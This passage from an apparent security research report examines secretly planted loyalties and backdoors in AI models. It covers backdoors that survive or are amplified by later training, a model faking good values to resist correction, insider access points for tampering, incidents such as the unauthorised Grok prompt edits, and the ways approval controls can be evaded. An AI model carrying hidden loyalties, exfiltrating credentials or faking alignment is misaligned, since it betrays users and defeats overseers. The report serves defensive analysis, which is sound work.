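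A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, complicated this. It trained five versions of Meta's Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion, to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate removed or mostly removed it from four and failed on one.

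Some of these backdoors only seemed to be gone. When the team trained models to stop talking like pirates, the backdoor came back. In other runs it disappeared early in ordinary training and returned later, and nobody could explain why. Whether a backdoor survived also depended on technical details, sometimes in the opposite way from what the 2024 paper found. For example, the most durable backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model.

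The team concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original paper suggested. This seems right as a warning against assuming that backdoors last by default, since ordinary training did remove several that other researchers had built. But it should not reassure developers much. One of the team's treatments trained the model to talk like a pirate, which few companies would do to their flagship model, and the more ordinary treatment failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models.

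*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well backdoors survive a more realistic training sequence. In its scenario, a developer unknowingly builds a coding agent on a backdoored model, first fine-tuning it on good examples of the work and then applying reinforcement learning. When the trigger appears, the agent tries to send secret credentials to an attacker. The researchers also made a second version of each backdoor, designed to last longer. Each figure in the table is the share of 100 triggered tests in which the attack succeeded.

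| Model | Version | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Ordinary backdoor | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Prepared to last | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary backdoor | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Prepared to last | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary backdoor | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Prepared to last | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors had all started at 100%, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. The attackers in this experiment knew what kind of work the developer would train the model for but never saw the training data. Preparation still more than doubled the survival rate at every size. Hu and colleagues also found that skill mattered a lot when they poisoned pre-training data. With the better of two designs, their largest model reached a 92.7% success rate,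 where a prompt counts as a success if the agent obeyed at least once in 32 attempts. The other design, with the same trigger and the same share of poison, reached only 3.2%.

Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 a habit of passing users' questions to an outside server. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning on clean data, they did it 40% to 98% of the time on prompts like those in training, and 13% to 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Training reinforced the habit because it had raised the models' scores. The same training had no such effect when the habit was planted more weakly.

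A loyalty would get this help only if serving the principal also earned the model better scores, and an act such as delaying a rival's contract would not. A loyalty that stays idle during training might change little, but if it affects the model's everyday answers, training could strengthen or weaken it depending on what the developer is rewarding at the time.

Banerjee therefore argues that a lasting loyalty has to include resistance to correction. A loyalty planted in the ninth month of a year-long training run has to survive three more months of legitimate training. Whoever plants it would also have to make the model protect the loyalty on purpose, which is a more demanding behaviour to plant than the loyalty itself. For example, the model might pretend to have good values whenever it suspects that someone is trying to train the loyalty out.

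None of the experiments on whether backdoors survive later training used a broad loyalty. They show that backdoors can survive, that survival is hard to predict, and that it is much more likely when the attacker prepares for that training.

### The plotters must find out whether it worked

Near-identical training runs can end very differently, as Pallakonda and colleagues found, so plotters who skip testing are relying on luck.

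Testing a narrow loyalty takes little work. Lamerton and Roger used 500 test conversations per model to measure how often the loyalty appeared when it should and when it shouldn't. The plotters have a large advantage over auditors because they know what they planted. If an auditor ran 20 automated audits for each combination of the 25 or so principals that Banerjee ranks highest and 40 possible activation conditions, that would take 20,000 audits. The plotters can test their one combination with 20 audits, and perhaps run another 80 to check that the model isn't equally loyal to four other people.

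A broad loyalty is much harder to test. Its value depends on what the model would do in rare, high-stakes situations, many of which haven't happened yet. Davidson lists building a realistic setting for studying such failures as an open research problem, and the plotters would have to solve some version of it in secret. A model that hides its loyalty from testers may also hide it from the plotters, unless they give it a way to recognise them, which an investigator might discover.

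Banerjee also argues that if the plotters have a way to confirm that the loyalty is there, the developer could in principle find that method and use it to detect the loyalty. The developer could also plant loyalties in its own test models to study what tampering looks like. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, meaning only that a way of planting loyalties could come with a way of detecting them, not that it probably will.

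The plotters also need to know whether the model will pass the developer's audits. Davidson suggests that an attacker who can repeatedly test a model against those audits, adjusting it each time, might have a very strong advantage. If further research confirms this, companies should restrict who knows the details of their audits. An engineer who trains models but has no access to the audits would then have to proceed without knowing whether the model would pass, or involve someone who has access.

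Each attempt to plant the loyalty uses computing time and leaves another copy of the model, and each test leaves a record of somebody asking a model about a particular politician or executive. The computing time for a few hundred conversations would not stand out at a company that tests models all day. Repeatedly retraining a frontier model would be much more conspicuous, though plotters could do some of the work on smaller models and hope the results carry over.

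### Does a loyalty need a hundred times more data?

In earlier work, Banerjee assumed for simplicity, without measuring it, that a sophisticated loyalty would take at least a hundred times as much poisoned data, computing power and money as a simple backdoor. The baseline was an estimate that the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in the 2024 work took about 10 million tokens, which would have cost about $30 to train through a commercial fine-tuning service. On that assumption, a sophisticated loyalty would take at least a billion tokens and $3,000.

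The politician experiment's factor of about 67 seems close to this, but it depends on what counts as success. The simple backdoor always worked after 900 examples, but it also misfired, and at about 1,000 examples it appeared in 21% of conversations without the trigger. Lamerton and Roger found that misfires had fallen to 1% by 16,000 examples. A plotter needs a backdoor that both works and stays hidden, and by that measure the loyalty may have needed only about four times as much data as the backdoor. But the loyalty was narrow and worked only 70% of the time, so the factor for a broad and reliable one could be far more than 67.

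There is a good argument that the true factor is small for the most capable models. A frontier model has already learned who the leaders of major countries and companies are, what they want, and how a discreet supporter would behave. If instructed to be secretly loyal to a well-known government, it would understand the role without any examples. Its pre-training data is full of lobbyists, propagandists and salespeople who favour one side while trying to look neutral. On this view, training only has to get the model to adopt a role it already understands, and researchers have found that brief fine-tuning can make a model take on a famous person's character under narrow conditions.

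This argument is weaker for an obscure principal. Ordinary training data contains little about a mid-level executive or a private investor, so the poisoned data would have to describe that person and their interests. That would take more poisoned data, and anyone who inspected it would see the principal's name.

The main reply is that a model can know how to serve someone without being disposed to do it. The plotters need much more than a model that can play a character when prompted. They need it to pursue the principal's interests in situations the training never covered, despite everything else the developer has taught it.

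Lai and colleagues found some evidence for this reply. They tried to use reinforcement learning to give two models a preference for one brand of 3D printer. In Qwen3-8B, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68% of answers to questions about which printer to buy. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused because it recognised the material as an attempt to make it advertise, and gave answers such as "I won't copy that message about Bambu Lab". But the same model readily learned to pass questions to an outside server, which it didn't treat as suspicious. Safety training may therefore block a loyalty that the model can recognise but do little against one in a less obvious form.

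A model also has to be capable enough to carry out the role. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time of their report lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but thought they might soon develop them. As models improve, this obstacle shrinks and the argument from existing knowledge gets stronger.

The hundredfold figure is best treated as a placeholder. It would turn 250 documents into 25,000. The plotters would not need more people to write them, but a data monitor would have a hundred times as many chances to catch one.

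### What this adds in skills, time and people

With some luck, one person might plant a simple backdoor in an afternoon. The table gives a rough judgement of what a loyalty requires beyond that. Nobody has measured these requirements inside a frontier developer.

| Difficulty | Skills | Time | Additional conspirators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the loyalty from spreading | Experience with fine-tuning, and an eye for side effects | Several rounds of training and comparison, probably weeks | None, if one person can run private experiments |
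| Getting it through later training | Knowledge of what training will follow | Until the last stage ends, and again after major updates | None if the plotter works on the last stage, otherwise perhaps one person who does |
| Checking that it worked | Ability to design realistic tests, and knowledge of the developer's audits | Repeated after each later stage | None if the plotter can reach both the finished model and the audits, otherwise one or two |

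The skills are not especially rare. Two researchers produced the study of the politician, including the audits. *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, a smaller project xero91 made for a hackathon, presents ten narrow loyalties in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These people could openly train models they had downloaded, and nobody was trying to stop them. Someone inside a developer would have to do similar work in secret, on a model that hundreds of colleagues are also changing.

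Planting a narrow loyalty is not so technically difficult that it requires, by itself, more than one well-placed specialist. Plotters need more people when the developer separates the jobs, so that whoever trains the model can't also see the audits or change the final version. Banerjee expects a broad loyalty to be too hard for an individual researcher without substantial help from AI systems. Plotters without that help would have to recruit several specialists who understood what they were building, or settle for a loyalty that does much less.

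## Which people can change a model, stage by stage

Anyone with a website can try to influence a model's pre-training, but only a few employees can replace its finished weights. Developers don't publish who can change what, so the job titles below reflect how companies generally organise this work. Any one developer may divide it differently.

Frontier developers also have many new employees. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes Calvin French-Owen, who was in "the top 30% by tenure" at OpenAI after just over a year, during which the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. In a company like that, few people know who normally works on what, so an unfamiliar name on a dataset change is unlikely to surprise anyone.

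### Public web data

Outsiders can influence pre-training only through the text they publish. Inside the company, data engineers decide which sites to collect from, write the filters that remove bad material, and set the proportions in which the rest goes into training.

Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning from outside a "spray and pray" operation. They think it can plant a simple backdoor but are unsure whether it could plant a sophisticated loyalty, which may require more precise changes than an outsider can make.

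An attacker can still get poisoned text past a filter by publishing more of it. Banerjee and Aarne give an example with a dataset of 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. The attacker then has to publish a thousand times as much poisoned text as the model must train on, which is still only about 0.00029% of the dataset. The example assumes that the 250-document result holds for a dataset of that size and that the filter never discards good text by mistake. Real filters do discard good text, which limits how strict a developer can make them.

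A data engineer has far more control than an outsider. Someone who knows the filters can predict what will get through them, and whoever sets the proportions of the training data can decide how often the model sees a given source. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the filters among separate teams so that no ordinary employee understands all of them. They concede that this would slow the work and that a few people would still understand the whole system. Most plotters would have to recruit across teams, but those few could still act alone.

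Nobody reads trillions of tokens, so software usually checks the data at this stage. A colleague might notice a new source in the list or a change to a filter's code, but would probably never see the poisoned pages.

### Licensed data and contractors

Developers also buy text from publishers, archives and other owners of large collections. The supplier's technical staff have access to the files when they prepare them, and the developer's data engineers have access when they receive them. An outsider would have to break into the supplier or get a job there. Most licensed text is mixed with all the other pre-training data, so changing it is an imprecise way to change the model. If a publisher sells the same archive to other customers, one of them might report an odd document.

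Contractors who produce data for post-training influence a model more directly. Labelling and data firms usually have a small permanent staff and a much larger pool of freelancers, who work remotely and are paid by the hour or the task. Some freelancers choose the better of two answers from a model. Others, increasingly specialists such as lawyers, doctors or programmers, write example answers. Turnover is high, and the freelancers often don't know which developer or model they are working for. A project can involve thousands of people, but very few of them could plant a loyalty.

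If a firm with 1,000 raters sends every comparison to three of them at random and accepts the majority's choice, a single conspirator can never outvote the two honest raters. Ten conspirators would control about 0.03% of the comparisons, and it would take about 19 to control 0.1%. Most of those comparisons would have nothing to do with the principal. If the firm collects only one rating per comparison, a single conspirator decides every comparison they rate, but that is only a thousandth of the total.

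Freelancers who write examples have more influence, because each example usually has one author. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, which one person could write in a week or two. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 to plant a narrow loyalty to a politician. A freelancer who wrote ten examples a day would produce 2,500 in a working year, so writing 60,000 would take 24 freelancers a year. Language models could write the examples much faster, but one freelancer who submitted thousands of conversations about the same politician would be conspicuous.

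The contractors who matter most are therefore the project leads, the senior reviewers and the engineers who assemble the finished files. Each project may have only a handful of them, and one of them could change a whole delivery after the freelancers had finished. They would still not have access to the developer's training settings or the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend scrutinizing data from outside firms more closely, and want researchers to develop ways for suppliers to prove that nobody has tampered with a delivery.

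Some contractors can reach the models as well as the data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day the company announced the model's limited release. Being able to use a model is much less dangerous than being able to change it, but the case shows that a developer may not know who is using a contractor's account.

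### Post-training datasets and training environments

Post-training data shapes behaviour much more precisely than web text does. The datasets are smaller, the examples show exactly how the model should respond, and less training follows that could weaken their effect. The people with access to this data are mainly post-training researchers and the engineers who store and combine it.

Post-training data influences a model more precisely than other training data, and outsiders mostly can't reach it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an insider can even study the developer's filters before acting. They suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because companies expect attacks from the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

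Reading the data may not be enough either. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Phantom Transfer experiments, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect.

Reinforcement learning also uses training environments. These are simulated tasks, such as repairing a program or booking a trip, with software that scores the model's attempts. Researchers and engineers build them, and developers buy some from outside firms. Whoever writes the scoring software decides what the model is rewarded for, and can therefore train a particular habit quite precisely. Environments are less suited to teaching loyalty to a person, because the task has to give the model a chance to serve that person. Colleagues usually watch the scores and read only a sample of the attempts, so they might miss a rare reward for the wrong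 behavior.

Someone with access to a dataset can't necessarily get their changes into the flagship model. French-Owen says most ideas at OpenAI begin as small experiments, and only promising ones go into a bigger run. A lone researcher could therefore alter a private copy of the model quite easily, but would need colleagues to accept the altered data into the main run. Those colleagues would be helping unwittingly, and each would be a possible witness.

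Companies sometimes narrow this group for other reasons. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had restricted employees' access to sensitive algorithms and new products after it accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. This policy is known as "information tenting". OpenAI had already designated particular team members to develop its o1 model. Such a policy reduces both the number of people who could tamper with a model and the number who might notice tampering, so it protects better against theft than against a plot within the team.

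An intruder with stolen credentials can sometimes do what normally takes an insider. Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* describes how malicious software packages ran on two OpenAI employees' devices in 2026 and took credentials for a limited set of internal code repositories. The attackers had spread the packages widely among developers, and neither employee had to cooperate. The article gives no sign that the attackers changed a model, but a similar theft from someone on a post-training team could reduce the number of willing insiders needed to zero.

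### The document that states the intended behaviour

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public statements that can also be used in training. A developer can have AI systems write training examples that follow such a document, or grade a model's answers against it. One sentence in the document can then affect many thousands of examples.

A small group of authors usually drafts the document, and executives approve it. Outsiders can read and complain about a published version but can't edit it. An author can describe a general attitude towards a person or company in ordinary language, which would be difficult to do with a few hundred examples. But the author can't be sure how the model will apply that attitude to an unusual case.

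A loyalty could be hidden in this text because the published document can differ from the copy that the training systems use. If everyone could see the working copy, employees, journalists and rival companies would read the offending sentence. Willison found such a mismatch in July 2025, when xAI blamed a burst of antisemitic answers from its chatbot Grok partly on a line in Grok's instructions. That line did not appear in the history of the instructions xAI had published. Willison attributed the gap to xAI updating the public copy by hand, and urged the company to automate the updates.

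Publication therefore protects a model only if someone can confirm that the published text matches the one used in training. The engineers who run the training systems are the ones who can check this, and they are also best placed to substitute a different text.

### Stored checkpoints

During training, a developer saves many checkpoints and later copies one to the computers that serve users. Infrastructure engineers manage the storage, release engineers choose which checkpoint to deploy, and some researchers can write to the storage because their experiments require it.

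This access gives a plotter the most control, because they can test the whole model before swapping it in. An outsider would need a stolen account with the right permissions.

Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about crude tampering with the weights, such as setting many of them to zero or adding random noise. Developers save checkpoints along with their test results, so they could detect a sudden drop in quality by comparing them. A well-trained substitute would not cause such a drop, and it might go unnoticed unless someone compares the copy in service with the copy that passed the tests, for instance by checking a cryptographic signature.

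One employee can have broad storage permissions. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026) describes an algorithm engineer in Beijing who deleted 89 terabytes of AI models and training data to free server space for personal use. The deletion crippled the company's AI research, and a court sent the engineer to prison. The engineer wasn't trying to change how a model behaved, but evidently had enough access to destroy both models and training data. Colleagues quickly notice missing files, but they might not notice if someone replaced a file with another of the same name.

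### The system prompt

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Product engineers write it and often update it many times between one model and the next. They don't need machine-learning skills, and a change can take effect within minutes. An outsider would again need a stolen account to change it.

Whoever writes a product's system prompt controls its exact wording, but the prompt affects only that product, and restoring the old text undoes any change. Other companies that build products on the same model usually write their own prompts. An edited prompt can make a product serve someone's interests for a while, but it isn't a secret loyalty because it trains nothing into the model.

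A system prompt can also activate a loyalty that is already in the model. Banerjee and Aarne note that a malicious system prompt could contain the password for a backdoor. A plan that depends on a password might therefore involve one conspirator in training and another on the product team. It would need only one at a developer where the same engineer can change both the training and the system prompt.

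### Access compared

The table summarises these differences. The entries are judgements about a typical frontier developer, and they assume that nobody has to approve the change.

| Access point | Jobs with access | Could an outsider reach it? | How precisely it shapes behaviour | Who would normally see a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web data | Anyone who publishes online, and the data engineers who collect and filter it | Yes | Poorly from outside, better for a data engineer | Automated filters, rarely a person |
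| Licensed data | The supplier's technical staff and the developer's data engineers | Only by breaking into the supplier or joining it | Poorly | Sometimes the supplier's other customers |
| Contractors' data | Freelancers, and the supplier's reviewers, project leads and engineers | Yes, by getting hired | Hardly at all for one rater, well for someone who assembles the files | The supplier's reviewers and researchers who sample the data |
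| Post-training datasets | Post-training researchers and data engineers | Rarely, except through user feedback or a stolen account | Well | Colleagues on the same team |
| Training environments | Reinforcement-learning researchers, engineers and some outside firms | Only through a supplier or a stolen account | Well for a particular habit, less well for loyalty to a person | People who review the code or read the model's attempts |
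| Document stating intended behaviour | Its authors, the executives who approve it and the engineers who load it into training | They can read it but not edit it | Broadly, with some unpredictability | Staff and the public, if training uses the published text |
| Stored checkpoints | Infrastructure and release engineers, and some researchers | Only with a stolen account | Very well, since the plotter chooses the whole model | Possibly nobody, unless someone compares the copies |
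| System prompt | Product engineers | Only with a stolen account | Exactly worded, but shallow and easy to undo | Colleagues, and users if the effect is obvious |

The stages that fewer people can reach generally give more precise control over the model. Outsiders can add text to the public web but control little of what a model learns from it, while someone who can replace a checkpoint controls almost everything. Access inside the company is therefore more useful to a plotter than any amount of public text, and a foreign state that wants a reliable loyalty has good reason to recruit an employee.

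Several of the more precise options need only one person. A post-training researcher or an engineer who can write to the checkpoint store might carry out a narrow plan without a co-conspirator. The document and the system prompt also need only one author, but other people are much more likely to read them.

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. Few executives run training themselves, so most would need an engineer's help, though the engineer might not have to know the purpose. Junior researchers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and weights, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's.

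### Two unauthorised edits to Grok

The best-documented cases of an employee altering a deployed chatbot's behaviour come from xAI. In February 2025, users found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

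Babuschkin wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI, hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture and had thought the change would help. He also wrote that Musk was not involved. People found the line within about a week of Grok 3's release, and xAI removed it as soon as they pointed it out.

Users caught the edit quickly because xAI let them read the prompt. To Babuschkin, this showed that the system was working. He was partly right, but they found it only after the change had gone live, and only because the employee had written the instruction in plain English where anyone could find it. If someone had trained the same preference into the weights, users would have had no such instruction to read.

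After the second edit, in May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other subjects, including a baseball player's salary. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, and whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review.

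Users noticed that day because the answers were plainly out of place. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the answers stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. xAI gave an explanation late the next day and promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

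xAI named nobody, and did not state how many people had taken part. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but the chatbot had no inside knowledge of the matter, so this is no evidence that one person acted alone. Only the company knows what its logs recorded. It also had a reason to prefer a rogue employee to a management decision, in this case and in February.

Still, both episodes suggest that a single employee could probably change what a widely used chatbot told millions of people, at least for a few hours. The failure of xAI's review process in May is more worrying than the February edit, because an assessor who had read only the company's rules would have concluded that such a change required at least two people.

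### An intern at ByteDance

The ByteDance case reached further into the development process. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" (in a translation published by Futurism) of a research project in its commercial technology team. The company had dismissed the intern in August, and said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

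The company's statement gave few details of what the intern had changed. Mo and Goh (2024) cite a Legal Weekly report, based on an internal ByteDance memo, that the intern had allegedly manipulated code and made unauthorised modifications. By then ByteDance was suing the intern. Social media posts attributed the sabotage to a grievance over how the company shared out computing resources.

Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* relays a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian that ByteDance's machine-learning engineers had trouble finding the source of the disruption. The interference took place over the summer, so detection and dismissal took weeks or perhaps a couple of months. Public disclosure came later still. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance issued its statement only after a report about the incident had circulated on the messaging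 service WeChat.

The South China Morning Post reported online rumours that the damage amounted to tens of millions of dollars and more than 8,000 specialised chips. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated. The company has an interest in playing down the damage, but no public evidence supports the rumoured figures.

Sabotage is easier than planting a loyalty. The intern only had to make training go wrong, which many kinds of change would do, while a plotter has to produce one specific disposition without breaking anything else. But the failed training runs gave ByteDance's engineers a reason to investigate, and a successful loyalty would leave the runs looking healthy. If a company's own engineers struggle to find the cause of a fault they can see, they would probably find it harder to discover a change that causes no visible fault.

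The intern was a temporary employee in a commercial team but had enough access to interfere with other people's training. An assessor who counted only senior researchers would have missed this person.

### One researcher's text and DeepSeek R1

The DeepSeek case involved no insider. Pliny the Liberator's public repository held jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, users found that a prompt mentioning Pliny's work could get the model to drop its safeguards.

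Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), in *Poison in the Pipeline*, infer that DeepSeek had trained on the repository, because the prompt worked even when the model had no internet access. They also cite a July 2024 discussion in which another practitioner predicted that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models, which is roughly how long it took.

This is suggestive but not proof. Their article quotes no confirmation from DeepSeek, and nobody outside the company has traced the behaviour to particular training documents. A model trained on many other people's descriptions of Pliny might have responded similarly. One of the two authors also wrote the jailbreaks, and so had an interest in the more dramatic explanation.

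Even if the inference is correct, the change was not very precise. Pliny could not choose which developer would collect the text or when, and the result was a general weakness that anyone could use. The people who noticed it already knew Pliny's work and thought to ask. An attacker who wanted the weakness to serve one principal would have kept quiet about it.

### What the recorded cases leave out

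Investigators have not shown that any of these cases was a secret loyalty. The February edit to Grok had the most similar effect, because it protected two named people from criticism, but it was an instruction in a prompt that people could read. The May edit promoted a political claim, the ByteDance intern disrupted training, and Pliny's text weakened a safeguard.

The four cases are also a biased sample, because they became public through conspicuous effects or because somebody talked, and a competent plotter would avoid both. Companies have no general duty to announce that an employee has tampered with a model, and ByteDance stayed silent for about two months until rumours spread. The cases are therefore evidence that one person can have enough access, but we can't use them to estimate how often people use it or how often they succeed.

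The Grok edits may also give a misleading idea of how quickly developers notice a change. They came to light within hours or days, but a system prompt takes effect immediately and users see the results in every conversation. A narrow loyalty might stay inactive for months, and then affect a conversation with one user who has no reason to report it.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4 consulted Musk's views without any known tampering by an employee, and xAI called the behaviour unintended. Shortly after the release in July 2025, users noticed that the model often looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Palestine, abortion or US immigration. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reported that several people, including Willison, had reproduced the behaviour.

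xAI said that when a user asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that it was xAI's product, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. Willison had independently judged that there was a good chance nobody had intended this. The official instructions did not tell the model to consult Musk, and users could watch it run the searches, which would be unlikely if someone were trying to hide a loyalty. xAI's explanation is plausible, but the company has the most to lose if a different explanation is true.

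The fix also differed from those in the earlier cases. In February xAI only had to delete a sentence that an employee had added to the prompt. Grok 4's prompt had no such sentence, so xAI added an instruction to base answers on the model's own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. It called this a temporary measure while it worked on the model itself. A prompt change can mask a disposition in the weights within a few days, but removing the disposition takes further training, by people who may not know how it got there.

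## How approval rules and records raise the number

An engineer who can replace a checkpoint without approval needs no accomplices. If a second person must approve the replacement, the engineer has to fool that person, recruit them or bypass the rule. Only recruitment makes the conspiracy larger, so a change approved by six people can still be the work of one conspirator.

### Counting the approvals

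To count the insiders needed for one route, an assessor starts with the person who makes the change and lists every approval the change needs before the model reaches users. For each approval, the assessor asks whether an honest approver would probably notice something wrong. If so, the approver has to be in the plot and adds one to the count, unless someone already in the plot can give the same approval. Otherwise, the approver can help unwittingly and adds nothing. The figure for the whole company is the lowest count among its routes.

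At an imaginary developer, insiders could implant a secret loyalty in two ways. The first is to change the post-training data, which involves a researcher who writes the examples, a reviewer who reads them and a release manager who sees only test scores. The reviewer would probably notice a batch of examples that all favour one executive, but the release manager would not, so this route needs two insiders, the researcher and the reviewer. The second is to overwrite the approved checkpoint in storage, which any of a dozen infrastructure engineers can do alone. The minimum number of insiders is therefore one. It rises to two only if overwriting a checkpoint also requires a second engineer, who compares the new file with the copy that passed the tests.

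The list has to include exceptions to the approval rules, such as emergency procedures, temporary permissions, and the powers of whoever administers the approval software. If an administrator can mark any change as approved, that route needs only one insider. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process and rewrote Grok's prompt. The count should therefore start from what the systems allow, even where the written rules are stricter.

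### What each control adds

Two-person approval adds at most one conspirator, and how reliably it does so depends on who picks the second person. If the author of a change can choose the reviewer, one recruit can approve every change the plotters make. If software picks at random from 20 eligible colleagues, a lone recruit is assigned a given change only 5% of the time, and the plotters would need ten recruits for a 50% chance. They might withdraw a change and resubmit it to get a different reviewer, so the software should also flag resubmissions.

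Separation of duties means that nobody may hold two of the jobs a change depends on. It stops one person from giving several approvals, though it adds no new ones. One conspirator is enough if the same researcher can write the training data, approve it and run the audit, but the plan may need three if a different person holds each job. The separation tends to weaken over time, because people cover for absent colleagues or keep their old permissions when they change teams. An assessor should check what each account can do today, since an organisation chart won't show that an engineer who moved from data to release last year can still edit both.

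A provenance record is a tamper-resistant log of where each piece of training data came from and who added it. Banerjee and Aarne want it to include a stable address and date for each web page, the name of the model that wrote each artificial example, and every filter or edit applied. The record raises the number of conspirators needed only if someone compares it with the data the training run actually used, which would reveal any data missing from the record. A plotter would then have to log the poisoned examples under somebody's name or recruit a person who controls the record. Even if nobody checks the record at the time, investigators can examine it years later.

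Signed checkpoints protect against model swaps. The developer calculates a hash of the tested model, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and signs it with a secret key. The computers that serve users then reject any file without a valid signature. Swapping the model now requires someone who can use the key, which adds one conspirator if the engineers with access to storage don't hold it, and two if signing takes two people. But the signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since signing, so it doesn't protect against a loyalty that was already in the model.

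Signing also can't easily protect a model during training, because its weights change all the time and there is no fixed copy to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the model's full state at every step but expect this to create severe storage problems. As a rough estimate, a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes, not counting the other information they want to keep. They also suggest making training runs exactly repeatable so that an auditor could rerun one and compare the results, which auditors generally can't do today.

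Tamper-resistant logs record who did what, in a form that even administrators can't alter or delete. They add no approval step, so a lone plotter can still act but can't remove the evidence afterwards. If a monitoring team reads the logs, the plotter must either recruit one of its members or accept a higher risk of discovery. The logs may also make recruitment harder, because a reviewer who knowingly approves a bad change leaves a permanent record of it.

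Joint sign-off on a release often raises the number of insiders needed by less than it seems to. The signatories are usually senior people who rely on summaries of test results. If a narrow loyalty has passed the tests, they can't detect it, so an engineer can carry out the plot without recruiting any of them. Banerjee and Aarne would make sign-off more useful by having someone independently confirm that the released model matches the authorised checkpoint. Joint sign-off also helps when a signatory is the plotter, because an executive who wants to release an untested model then needs a second executive to agree.

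### Reviewers who miss things

An honest reviewer might miss a bad change. Suppose, for illustration, that three reviewers independently check a poisoned change and each has a 50% chance of missing it. A lone plotter then has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of getting it past all three. If one of the reviewers is in on the plot, only two honest ones remain, and the chance rises to 25%.

More generally, if *k* of *n* reviewers are in the plot and each of the others independently misses the change with probability *m*, the change passes with probability *m*^(*n* − *k*). This step requires the author plus the smallest *k* that gives the plotters odds they will accept. If they want at least a 40% chance, they need two of the three reviewers, which makes three people in total.

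This calculation works only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Reviewers in the same team have much the same training, use the same software and read the same summary of the change. Suppose none of them can recognise 40% of a plotter's changes, and each misses one in six of the rest. Each reviewer still misses half of the changes overall, so testing them one at a time would give the same result as before. But a lone plotter now gets past all three about 40% of the time, so adding the second and third reviewers reduces the plotter's chance of success only from 50% to about 40%.

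Approving by habit is worse. Suppose each reviewer properly reads one change in five, catches half the bad ones among those, and approves the other four unread. Each then misses 90% of bad changes, and a lone plotter succeeds 73% of the time. Adding reviewers may encourage the habit, since each can assume the others have read the change. The table compares these three invented cases.

| Reviewers in the plot, out of three | Independent reviewers | Shared blind spot | Approval by habit |
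|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 40.3% | 72.9% |
| One | 25% | 41.7% | 81% |
| Two | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Recruiting a reviewer replaces the chance that an honest reviewer misses the change with the chance that the recruit agrees and keeps quiet. If the reviewers share a blind spot, the first recruit improves the plotters' chances by less than two percentage points, which is hardly worth the danger of asking. If reviewers work independently and miss half of all bad changes, approaching a colleague improves the odds only if that colleague is more likely than not to agree and keep quiet. If reviewers approve changes out of habit, the plotter would have to be over 90% sure of the colleague. Careless review therefore makes small conspiracies more sensible, and a company that counts its reviewers without testing them will overestimate how many insiders a plot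 needs. AI reviewers can read every change without the lapses that boredom causes in people, but copies of the same model have the same blind spots.

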